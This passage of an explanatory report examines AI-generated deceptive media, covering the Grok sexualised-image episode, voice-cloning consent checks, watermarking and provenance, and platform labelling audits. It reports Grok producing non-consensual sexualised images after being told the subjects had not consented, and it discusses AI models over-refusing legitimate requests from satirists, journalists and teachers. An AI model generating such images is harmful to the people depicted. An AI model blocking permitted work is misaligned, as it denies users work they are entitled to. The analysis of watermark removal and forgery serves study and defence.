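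The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, which is the figure usually cited for the scale of this. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period, worked out what share were sexualised, and scaled up. Sampling error makes little difference to a total that large, but it matters more for the estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children, which implies only about 100 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 18,500 and 27,500. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, presents the estimate as a minimum by writing of "at least" 23,000 images.

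A bigger limitation is that the researchers looked at the pictures without the prompts behind them, so they couldn't tell how many began as photographs of real people or how many of those people had consented. Some of the 3 million may therefore show invented adults, or users who uploaded pictures of themselves. The researchers also counted underwear and swimwear as sexualised. The number is a fair estimate of how much sexualised material Grok made, but not of how many victims there were.

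On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. This linked each request to payment details, but subscribers could still make intimate images of people, and non-subscribers could use Grok's separate app. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the account from creating such images. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the move and kept its investigation open.

Reuters journalists then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites the Reuters finding and reports that Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok in October.

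The journalists' prompts were not typical of what users ask for, so the two rates don't measure how often Grok refused ordinary requests. Still, hidden intent had little to do with the failure. A developer normally can't know whether the person in a photograph agreed, but here the users told Grok that the person had not, and it made most of the images anyway. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or similar prompts, so a refusal was technically possible.

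Regulators moved quickly at first. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Neither investigation has led to a published decision on Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on 14 October, and Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. Ofcom is concentrating on illegal content. It has dropped the part of the case about protecting children from pornography for now, after X fixed a fault in its age checks that was not directly connected to the Grok reports. If Ofcom finds grounds to believe X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

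On 3 December, the week an EU ban on nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle still described the Commission's investigation as a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules. X made its main changes within about two weeks of Ofcom's first contact, which suggests that public attention and the threat of penalties had some effect. The people in the pictures have waited eleven months for a ruling on whether X should have prevented the images.

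### Consent checks for voices

The script of a fraudulent call can be ordinary, so most protection against voice cloning has to come from checking that the person whose voice is being cloned agreed to it.

In the Consumer Reports assessment of March 2025, four of six products accepted a ticked box. A ticked box records a promise, which may help the company in a later dispute, but a fraudster can easily tick it too. The other two products asked for more, such as a consent statement that the speaker reads aloud, so companies can evidently stay in business with a stronger check. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested six popular audio-cloning tools with the voices of well-known politicians and got convincing clones in about 80% of 240 attempts. Space Daily mentioned this test in its coverage of the Midjourney findings.

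Both tests are old for such a fast-moving product, and the companies may have changed their checks since. Averages across products are also a poor guide to how well people are protected, because fraudsters blocked by one company can switch to another. If two companies out of six are careful, fraud doesn't fall by a third.

A consent check also needs an exception for patients who can no longer read a phrase aloud. A company could have an employee review other evidence, such as a letter from a speech therapist. That takes longer and costs more than an automatic match, and a fraudster might try to exploit the exception.

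### False refusals and who pays for them

In these image tests, researchers at the Brennan Center and the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent only requests that the tools should refuse, so a tool that refused everything would have got a perfect score. Neither group set out to measure false refusals, which would require testing harmless requests too.

Companies' counts of refused requests don't show how many were deceptive. OpenAI said that it rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the American presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before the 2024 election, but that total doesn't separate would-be deceivers from people who wanted a picture for a birthday card. If 5% of the requests were deceptive, OpenAI would have turned away 12,500 deceptive requests and 237,500 legitimate ones, or 19 legitimate requests for every deceptive one. That could still be worthwhile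 if a convincing fake of a candidate does great harm and a missing birthday card does very little, but the total alone isn't enough to tell.

Researchers have measured the problem more directly in text models. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are not. Across 32 language models, those that refused more of the toxic prompts in a separate set also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. In effect, many developers had made their models safer by making them more cautious about all requests. Newer models may do better, and a text benchmark can't supply a false-refusal rate for faces or voices. Still, the results show why a vendor's catch rate means little without its false-refusal rate.

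These restrictions do the most harm to people whose legitimate work resembles deception, such as satirists. California governor Gavin Newsom has posted AI images of himself and his political opponents as a running parody of Trump's social media, though he had signed a bill against deceptive election content the year before. After the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested the major platforms' restrictions on depicting public figures, Columbia Journalism Review described them as a patchwork. A satirist can't easily predict which tools will draw a particular joke and which will refuse.

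Journalists and teachers sometimes need the fake itself. When Michigan Public (2024) asked ChatGPT for a picture of someone stuffing a ballot drop box, it declined to make anything that people could interpret as depicting election fraud. The refusal was reasonable as a defence against deception, but it would also have blocked a reporter illustrating an article on false fraud claims, or a teacher who wanted her class to practise spotting them. A picture with a visible mark across it could be acceptable to these users and would be useless to most deceivers. However, as the ChatGPT memo shows, this compromise fails as soon as another mode or tool will remove the mark.

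False refusals also hinder honest people more than dishonest ones. Someone planning a fraud will often try a second tool, while a teacher with twenty minutes to prepare a lesson is more likely to give up. Developers could reduce the harm by giving a reason for each refusal, offering a safer alternative and allowing appeals, though an appeal only works if someone at the company reads it.

### What happens when users run the model themselves

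Most of these safeguards disappear with an open-weight model, and the rest become weaker. Filters run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the download unless the developer includes them, and even then a user can leave them out. The user also writes the system prompt, and the developer has no account to ban. Refusal training comes with the parameters, but the user can weaken it with further training. Removing material from the training data lasts longest, although a user can restore some of the missing ability by training the model on suitable pictures.

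Protect Democracy's *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* already made this argument when Meta's LLaMA-2 was a leading open model. The argument is about what users can do, not how much abuse actually involves open models.

The best evidence concerns sexual images. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons that adapt an open image model to depict a particular person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the add-ons targeted identifiable women. Refusals built into hosted models can't stop people from using these add-ons. The figures can't be converted into a share of all sexual deepfakes, because they count downloads rather than images, some people download many add-ons, and some of the resulting pictures will be harmless.

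The Grok case suggests that the share made with hosted tools can also be very large. Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days and required no technical skill. At least some of its users would not have bothered to set up a model on their own computer. The Brennan researchers didn't need an open model either, because hosted tools gave them convincing fakes of every kind they tried. As long as that is true, an election propagandist has little reason to set one up. But someone who wants sexual images of a particular woman already has thousands of add-ons to choose from, and a stricter hosted tool will stop only users who can't or won't switch to an open model.

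## Marking outputs with labels, metadata and watermarks

A developer that can't tell a satirist from a fraudster can give both the image they asked for and attach information about where it came from. Marking usually burdens honest users less than a refusal because they still get the image, but it doesn't prevent deception by itself.

The simplest mark is a visible label, such as the letters "AI" in the corner of a picture. Viewers can read it without the software that metadata and watermarks require. However, a beginner can crop the label out, or paste one onto a genuine photograph, so visible labels mainly help with content whose makers didn't want to deceive anyone.

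### Signed provenance records

A provenance record under the C2PA standard starts with a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The camera or image generator puts the hash in a record, along with statements about the file, such as that an AI model made it or that someone cropped it. It then signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. The record comes with a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular company or device. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes a design in which each camera has its own key and the manufacturer vouches for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names Leica's M11-P, from October 2023, as the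 first consumer camera to sign its pictures in the C2PA format.

Verification software recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the record. A mismatch means the file has changed since signing. The software then uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, and this check fails if anyone has altered the record. Finally, it looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers, because a fraudster can produce a valid signature with their own key.

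If the file passes the signature check, the checker knows that nobody has altered the record since a particular key signed it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that this doesn't make the statements in the record true. Even a true record can mislead, because a camera pointed at a printed fake would correctly record that it took a photograph.

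The checks are also less dependable than the cryptography behind them. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the C2PA specifications and tested products that follow them. In one of their examples, a user got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

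The researchers also changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. The phone had left the location outside the protected part of the file so that owners could delete it for privacy. A picture from an Arizona government pilot passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

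Most of these faults look fixable. Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Buyers should not treat C2PA certification as a security audit, because the certifiers rely largely on what companies report about their own products and don't examine the source code.

### Watermarks in images

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive when a program discards the attached metadata. In one common method, the developer trains two neural networks together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder hides a short message in a picture by changing many pixels by amounts too small to notice, and the decoder tries to recover it. Between these two steps, the training program compresses, crops or blurs the picture, so the encoder learns to spread the message in patterns that survive such changes.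 Other methods place a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts, so the picture already carries the mark when it is generated.

The detector measures how closely a picture matches the expected pattern and reports a watermark if the score is above a threshold. An unmarked picture will match partly by chance, so the threshold determines the false-alarm rate. The watermark typically carries a message of 30 to 256 bits, which is far too short for an editing history but long enough for an identification number that can lead to a full provenance record in the developer's database.

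### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to influence the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The well-known KGW method uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into two random-looking halves. The software slightly raises the probabilities of the tokens in one half, the favoured half, and the model then picks a token as usual. The split changes at every step, so no word is always favoured.

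Suppose a detector with the key checks a passage of 200 tokens. It reconstructs the split at each step and counts how many tokens came from the favoured half. A person writing without the key would pick a favoured token about half the time, so the expected count is about 100. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies by chance, is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. A count of 130 is therefore 30 ÷ 7.07 = 4.2 standard deviations above the expected count. Only about one unmarked passage in 70,000 would score that high.

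The watermark is easier to detect in longer texts. With the same 65% share of favoured tokens, a 50-token message is only 2.1 standard deviations above chance, a score that about one unmarked message in 50 would reach. An 800-token article is 8.5 standard deviations above chance. Rewriting also weakens the signal. If someone rewrites the 200-token passage so that only half the original tokens survive, those 100 tokens contribute about 65 favoured ones and the 100 new tokens about 50. The total of 115 is only 2.1 standard deviations above chance.

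A text watermark also works only where the model has more than one plausible next word. After "2 + 2 =" there is one sensible token, and a watermark that changed it would make the answer wrong. Code and factual statements offer fewer such choices than stories do, so their watermarks are weaker.

The watermark in Claude, Anthropic's model, uses a related method but doesn't favour half the vocabulary. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When either "overcast" or "grey" would do, Claude chooses using a number derived from the key and the preceding words, instead of the random number an ordinary model would use. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can test whether they fit the numbers it produces.

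### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting identifies a known picture without adding anything to the file. A program reduces the picture to a coarse summary, such as the pattern of light and dark across a grid, and turns this into a "soft" hash. Unlike the hash in a provenance record, a soft hash changes little or not at all when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. A service stores the fingerprints of known items in a database, computes a fingerprint for each new item and looks for a close match. Investigators of child sexual abuse material use PhotoDNA to recognise known images this way, and YouTube's Content ID does the same for copyrighted material.

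Fingerprint matching works on content from any source, including open-weight models, but only after somebody has added a copy to the database. It will therefore miss a new fake the first time it appears. Two different pictures can also produce the same fingerprint, so in serious cases a person should review matches before anyone acts on them.

### What Microsoft found by combining them

Because each method fails differently, developers often propose using them together. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) worked out what a checker could conclude from each combination of results. They assumed that a developer had made and signed the file on secure servers, added a watermark and stored both the record and a fingerprint. Afterwards, for example, the attached record might match the file, fail to match or be missing, and the watermark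 might be readable but lead to a record for a different version of the picture.

Of the 60 combinations listed, 20 gave high-confidence results. In all 20, the hash in a signed record exactly matched the file. The record was still attached in 16. In the other four, the attached record was missing or didn't match, but the watermark led to a stored record that matched. A watermark without a matching record was never enough, and neither was a fingerprint.

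The combinations aren't equally likely, so one in three is not the success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no usable result until C2PA is more widespread. Recompressing a picture also changes its hash, so a harmless copy may no longer match exactly and fall to low confidence, even if its watermark is still readable. Since many platforms recompress uploads or strip their metadata, high-confidence results will be scarce where most people see pictures. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has a stake in signed records, but that doesn't change the fact that only an exact hash can rule out small changes to a file.

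The study recommends that public checking tools show only high-confidence results by default and leave weaker results to forensic investigators. One reason is what it calls a reversal attack, which can make a genuine image look synthetic. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph uses an AI editing tool to make a trivial change, perhaps to a patch of sky. The editing tool correctly records that AI altered the picture and adds its watermark. A crude checker that detects the watermark then reports that the picture is AI-generated or AI-modified, and viewers dismiss the event in the photograph.

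Stronger cryptography wouldn't help here, because no one has forged anything. The defence is for the checker to show more of the record. If it displays the original picture and highlights the altered patch, a viewer can see that the edit doesn't matter. This fails if the record is missing and only the watermark remains, which is also when a platform may be most tempted to rely on the watermark.

Reversal can also make an AI picture pass as a camera photograph, if someone removes its marks and signs it with a stolen key. The Nikon case shows that this is a real risk. Young and colleagues consider high-confidence results unattainable for ordinary offline cameras, because the owner can often tamper with the software that writes the record. They recommend secure hardware inside the camera.

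### How well marks survive editing and attack

A screenshot or a change of format is enough to remove a provenance record, even when nobody intends to deceive. Watermarks survive better, but how much better depends on the watermark and the edit. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a shared test in which detectors were set to wrongly flag one unmarked picture in 1,000. The table shows the share of marked pictures that detectors still recognised.

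| Watermark | After an AI model regenerated the picture | After edits to the whole picture | After edits to part of it | After conversion to video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE-R (2025) | 99.8% | 93.0% | 96.5% | 36.3% |
| TrustMark (2023) | 21.7% | 69.0% | 68.2% | 39.6% |
| StegaStamp (2020) | 91.6% | 78.7% | 99.0% | 30.9% |
| RivaGAN (2019) | 11.3% | 14.8% | 45.6% | 3.2% |

The older StegaStamp beat TrustMark in three of the four tests, but it also altered the picture more. Converting the image to video defeated every watermark more than half the time. This is a problem because any user can now ask a model to animate a photograph. The best survival rates for everyday edits are high. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, lists Google's SynthID-Image as surviving more than 99% of common edits.

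These tests mostly measure accidents and routine editing. Deliberate attacks are much more successful. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that a published removal attack made detectors for four research watermarks perform worse than chance, scoring an unmarked picture higher than an attacked one more than nine times in ten. A related forgery attack put convincing false marks on other pictures using only one marked example. The paper promotes its own, sturdier watermark, so there was an incentive to choose weak competitors. But Jia and colleagues cite a separate audit of a different family of image generators, which also found that one marked picture could be enough to remove or imitate a watermark.

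Forgery deserves as much attention as removal, because a forged watermark misleads viewers rather than just leaving them without information. It could make a genuine photograph of a massacre look like AI output. Defending against one attack can weaken the defence against the other. In tests of a watermark called BitMark, *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) found that the scores of some pictures after a removal attack overlapped with those of some forgeries, so no threshold could separate them. An operator who lowers the threshold to recognise damaged marks will accept more forged ones.

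Designers are trying to avoid this trade-off. *Reject and Report* (2026) describes a watermark whose detector raises an alert when it finds signs of forgery. In one set of tests, the detector accepted at most 1.8% of forgeries built to avoid the alert. The paper leaves some stronger attacks for later work, and other people often find weaknesses in new watermarks that at first looked secure.

Text watermarks are the most fragile. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested freely available paraphrasing tools on marked texts that a detector had recognised. Paraphrasing removed the KGW watermark from every text and the watermark of a research version of SynthID from 58 of 59. That version had recognised only 20% of marked texts before paraphrasing, so it would catch about 0.3% afterwards. It also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%) as watermarked.

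Those results may understate how well companies' own systems perform, because the researchers tested a public toolkit and not Google's product. SynthID did better in an independent test that the same paper cites, still detecting about half of the texts after paraphrasing and 23% after translation. Even at those rates, someone who wants to remove a text watermark has a good chance of succeeding without knowing how it works.

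### How many generators apply marks

Many tools add no mark, so a deceiver may have nothing to remove. In the most detailed count, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig made at least two pictures with each of 50 popular image generators and examined the files and the companies' documentation. They found that 19 generators (38%) added machine-readable marks, though five of these marked only some of their pictures. Twelve used metadata labels, which are easy to delete, and only eight used invisible watermarks.

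Companies that ran their own models did best, with eight out of ten applying marks. Marks often disappeared when another company built a product on the same model. Of ten open-weight models and demonstrations on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, only two produced marked pictures. Nine of the 50 generators added a visible label, but five of those let users avoid it, sometimes by paying. The other four make up the 8% that the study reports as adequately labelled.

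Outsiders struggle to find out who uses watermarks. *AI Watermarking* (2026) identifies only Google, Meta and Amazon as having deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025. Rijsbosch and colleagues had already found them in eight products, six of which didn't disclose them. These six used an open-source watermarking library that came with popular image models.

Today's share is probably higher than 38%, because an EU duty to mark AI output took effect for new systems on 2 August 2026. Wu and colleagues note that systems already on the market had until 2 December. About 190 companies and organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice. The share of generators that add marks is a poor guide to the share of pictures that carry them, since a few large services produce a great many pictures. It is an even poorer guide to how much deceptive content is marked, because people making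 such content can choose tools that don't add marks.

### What a missing mark means

A valid mark can show that content came from, or passed through, a participating tool. Content without a mark may still be synthetic, because the generator may not add marks or someone may have removed them.

The absence of a mark is weak evidence that a picture is not AI-made. Suppose that half of 1,000 pictures are AI-made and that 40% of those still carry a readable mark. A checker will find 200 marks. Of the 800 pictures without one, 300 are AI-made, so finding no mark lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 50% to 37.5%. The reduction should be even smaller for deceptive pictures, because deceivers have a reason to avoid marks and ordinary users don't. A bank that treated the absence of a mark on a passport photograph as a sign of authenticity would make fraud easier for anyone using a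 tool that doesn't add marks.

Treating everything without a mark as suspect would work only if nearly every camera and editing program signed its output and nearly every service kept those signatures. Until then, this policy would mainly discredit people with older phones.

### Identity and surveillance

A signed record can also endanger the person who made the picture. A press photographer may want her name attached to her work, but an activist who films police violence may not. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* warns that identifying the signer could expose creators to retaliation, coercion or unwanted tracking. C2PA doesn't require a personal name, and a record can identify only the camera maker or the software. But a certificate tied to one device could link all the pictures taken with it, so identifying who took one could reveal who took the rest.

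Microsoft's cryptographers are studying ways to sign under a pseudonym or with stronger anonymity, and have released a prototype. A pseudonym would let a newsroom see that the same unknown person had sent it reliable footage before, but anonymity makes it harder to hold a dishonest signer to account. For now, the record may expose the activist if she signs, and people who have grown used to signed pictures may doubt hers if she doesn't. Young and colleagues raise the second problem about citizens' footage of human rights abuses.

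Watermarks can create the same danger less visibly. Images and videos have room for a code that identifies the account that made them. Such a code would help police trace a blackmailer, but it would also help an authoritarian government trace a satirist. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) warns that surveillance could become the economic reason for companies to adopt watermarks. Text has much less room for identifying codes, and Anthropic states that its text watermark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or the conversation.

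### The dispute over Claude's watermark

The drawbacks of watermarking for ordinary writers became a subject of public debate in August 2026, when Anthropic introduced its text watermark to comply with the EU rules. The company applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it by region. Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) reported a noticeable wave of cancelled subscriptions.

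The evidence goes against some users' fear that the watermark would make Claude write worse. When Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users, their ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Uuk (2026) also reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected the claim.

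A stronger complaint was that watermarks could also mark the work of people who use AI only to edit their own writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned communications staff that using AI to clean up, translate or format a press release could add an AI signature to it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, pointed out that the EU rules exempt standard editing such as grammar correction, but that a watermark built into the model can't distinguish text the model drafted from text it only corrected.

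Anthropic replied that the watermark affects only the words Claude chooses, and for light proofreading the arithmetic mostly supports this. If the model changes 20 tokens in a 1,000-token essay, a rough estimate based on the half-vocabulary method is that those changes would contain about 13 favoured tokens instead of 10. The whole essay would then have about 503 instead of 500, which is 0.2 standard deviations above chance and too small a difference for any sensible detector to report.

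If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the translation gets the full watermark because Claude chose every English word. A detector can't distinguish it from a paper Claude wrote from scratch, even though the ideas and argument are the researcher's. Meanwhile, a student who dishonestly submits an essay Claude wrote can avoid detection by paraphrasing it until the watermark disappears. The metadata attached to files Claude produces has a similar problem. It records that Claude made or processed the file, though someone may only have asked Claude to convert a picture from one format to another.

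Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), objected that a watermark reduces every kind of AI use to a yes or no. He expects people hostile to AI to use detectors to accuse writers who use AI reasonably. How far that happens will depend on who has the detector. Anthropic now offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and some other groups, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. This keeps the detector away from casual accusers but gives it to schools and universities, whose staff can punish students and may not know how to interpret a probability.

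Anthropic says that a detected mark means only that Claude may have processed the content. A university could therefore treat a mark as a reason to ask the student how they worked, never as proof of cheating. It should also ask for the detector's false-alarm rate on the kind of writing its students produce. The research version of SynthID had a false-alarm rate of 5.4% on paraphrased human text. At that rate, 10,000 honest essays would produce 540 false alarms. With a threshold of 4.2 standard deviations, they would probably produce none if chance worked exactly as in the example.

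### Measuring the flow of synthetic content

Marks are useful even if they don't catch every fake. Signed records let honest publishers show that a picture is theirs and that nobody has altered it since signing. Watermarks catch careless deceivers and make others spend time removing them or use a different tool. Adding a mark costs little for a company whose model is already running. Susser and colleagues see this low cost as a risk too, because governments may require marks to look active and then postpone harder decisions.

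They argue that watermarks are better suited to measuring how much synthetic content flows through a platform. They compare this to wastewater testing, which lets epidemiologists follow the spread of a disease through a city without diagnosing any individual. In the same way, a music service could estimate how many of its new tracks come from AI, or a preprint site could track the amount of AI-written text in its papers, without accusing a particular musician or scientist.

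Errors that would be serious in a single case can be corrected in a total. Suppose a platform checks a million posts for one company's watermark and the detector flags 6% of them. From tests on known examples, the platform knows that the detector recognises 50% of posts from that company's model and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A standard correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share flagged, then divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

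(6% − 1%) ÷ (50% − 1%) = 10.2%

About 102,000 posts therefore came from the company's model. The detector missed half of them, and nearly 9,000 of its 60,000 flags were wrong, so it would be a poor basis for removing individual posts. The detector can still give a useful estimate of the total. If the platform repeats the measurement every month, it can see whether the share is rising.

The estimate is accurate only if the two error rates are. Susser and colleagues consider watermarks easier to calibrate than wastewater tests, because the same protocol controls both inserting and detecting the mark. That is true of unedited output, but people may have cropped, translated or paraphrased a post before it reaches a platform. If the real catch rate were 25% instead of 50%, the same 6% flag rate would mean that about 21% of posts came from the model. A platform would need to test the detector on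 realistically edited posts and repeat the tests as editing habits change.

The method also misses content from any generator that doesn't use a known watermark, so a rising figure could mean more synthetic content or just more companies marking it. It counts harmless posts along with deceptive ones, so a platform that wanted to estimate synthetic deception would need people to check the claims in a sample of marked posts. That sample would still miss posts whose marks deceivers had removed.

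## Detection, labelling and removal by platforms

Platforms can act on fakes that carry no mark, but the big social networks still rely heavily on marks and on what uploaders tell them. In the most detailed recent audit, two-thirds of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects had no label.

### From upload to removal

A platform's first controls come before it sees any content. It can ask new users for a phone number or an identity document and require advertisers to prove who they are before their first advert runs.

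Platforms can ask people who upload a video whether AI made it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of four platforms in August 2026. TikTok and YouTube require creators to disclose realistic AI content. Instagram requires this only for video and audio, so photorealistic still images are exempt. X offers a label but does not require creators to use it. Disclosure takes little effort and works well when creators are honest, but fraudsters will not disclose.

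Software can read any provenance record or watermark in a file and compare the file's fingerprint with those of known fakes. A new fake without marks will pass both checks, so some platforms also run a detector, which is a classifier trained on many real and synthetic examples. It learns statistical differences between them, such as odd patterns of noise, and gives each new file a score. Detectors tend to do worse on files from generators missing from their training examples, and on files that have lost fine detail through compression.

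YouTube introduced an internal detector in May 2026. Creators can remove a label added by this detector, but not one based on a more reliable signal. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain evidence, although a deceiver can presumably remove the label as easily as a creator whose work was mislabelled.

The platform then chooses a response, from a label or a warning screen to removing the post or suspending the account. Serious cases often need human review, but platforms receive far more posts than their reviewers can check. In 2025 Meta's systems flagged a manipulated video about the extradition of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte and reduced its visibility outside the United States. They also queued it for fact-checkers, who never reached it because of the volume of posts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*.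 About 100,000 people saw it. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, noted in *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label* that fact-checkers had already dealt with nearly identical videos. Better matching might therefore have caught this one without another review.

### What four platforms label

Rijsbosch and colleagues measured how often platforms label AI content. At the end of August 2026, they used new accounts to search Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 20 keywords. Fifteen were subjects on which deception could harm the public, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and five were AI terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". After removing duplicates and posts from before August 2023, they had 10,722 posts.

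Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts by hand, 400 from the public-risk keywords and 100 from the AI keywords. They followed guidelines the European Commission had published in July. A post counted as a deepfake if it realistically showed something that exists or plausibly could, and if a viewer with little digital experience might believe it after watching once. They judged 177 posts to be generated or manipulated, and 75 of those to be deepfakes, including 43 from the public-risk keywords.

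Only 14 of those 43 deepfakes (33%) carried a platform label. The paper's abstract describes the labels as platform-applied, but the count seems to include some that creators set themselves, because X and YouTube don't clearly show who set a label. The platforms' own detection rate may therefore be below 33%. The sample is also small, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 20% to 47%. Labels were much more common on posts found with the AI keywords, perhaps because someone who writes "madewithai" under a video is also likely to label it.

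The deepfakes with view counts had a median of 160,000 views and a mean of 8 million, so a few had very large audiences. When the researchers looked again two to four weeks later, four of the deepfakes had disappeared, three from TikTok and one from Instagram.

On 21 September the researchers ran a more controlled test. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, 15 of which had machine-readable marks. They posted all the files on each platform except YouTube, where they posted only the eight videos. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

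| Platform | Public-risk posts with an AI label | AI-keyword posts with an AI label | Test uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | 1% | 18% | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The first two columns give shares of all the posts collected, including genuine ones, so a low figure could mean either poor labelling or little AI content. The uploads test labelling more directly, and their results are close to a best case because the researchers did not try to remove the marks.

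Whether platforms labelled a file depended heavily on the tool that made it. They labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini, but only one of seven from the Chinese video generator Kling AI. TikTok and YouTube did not label OpenAI's files, even though these carried C2PA records that a free public checker could read. But Instagram and YouTube each labelled a file from Luma that had only a visible watermark, which suggests their own detectors sometimes work.

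Instagram's 82% also appears to include six labels, out of 14, that were only in the post's description, where a viewer has to tap to find them. Without those, Instagram labelled 8 of 17. Across the full set of 10,722 posts, 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 100% on TikTok and X.

The audit's limits could make platforms look better or worse than they are. The audit could only include posts that were still online, so platforms get no credit for removing deepfakes quickly. The researchers also required clear signs before calling a post synthetic, so they probably mistook the most convincing fakes for real posts. Five posts that they had judged genuine or unclear carried an AI label, and there is no way to know whether the labels or the researchers were wrong. Before discussing their differences, pairs of coders agreed 84% of the time on whether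 a post was a deepfake. The upload test used one account, one kind of scene and one day. Rijsbosch and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as platform-wide rates or as a ranking of the companies.

### Marks that disappear after upload

The researchers also downloaded their test posts where the platforms allowed it and found that most of the original marks were gone. The main exceptions were signals that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still detect, which fits the general pattern that watermarks survive better than attached records.

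A platform that reads a mark, labels the post and then strips the mark informs only its own users. If someone downloads the video and posts it on another network, that network has to assess it again with less evidence than the first one had. Of the four platforms, only TikTok consistently attached its own AI signals to downloaded files, including a C2PA record. The other three could presumably do the same.

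It would also help if platforms read more kinds of mark. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, explained one failure in a March 2026 test. Meta's generator declares AI content in a standard metadata field, but the IPTC said that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check it. Instagram recognised some of the same images.

Outsiders can't get a full account of platforms' labelling from official records. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain their moderation decisions to users and send those explanations to a public EU database. But Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter the four platforms' entries for labelling decisions. Only Instagram and X seem to use the database's "synthetic media" tag, and only Instagram's entries allow a useful breakdown. From January 2025 to September 2026, 9.31% of Instagram's explanations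 concerned content with that tag, and in 99.97% of those cases Instagram had removed or demoted the content. The database barely records Instagram's AI labels, even though they appeared throughout the audit. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026), which similarly found that the entries for synthetic media were mostly restrictions on visibility.

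### Why the audits can't be lined up

Earlier audits produced a wide range of labelling rates, mainly because they measured different things.

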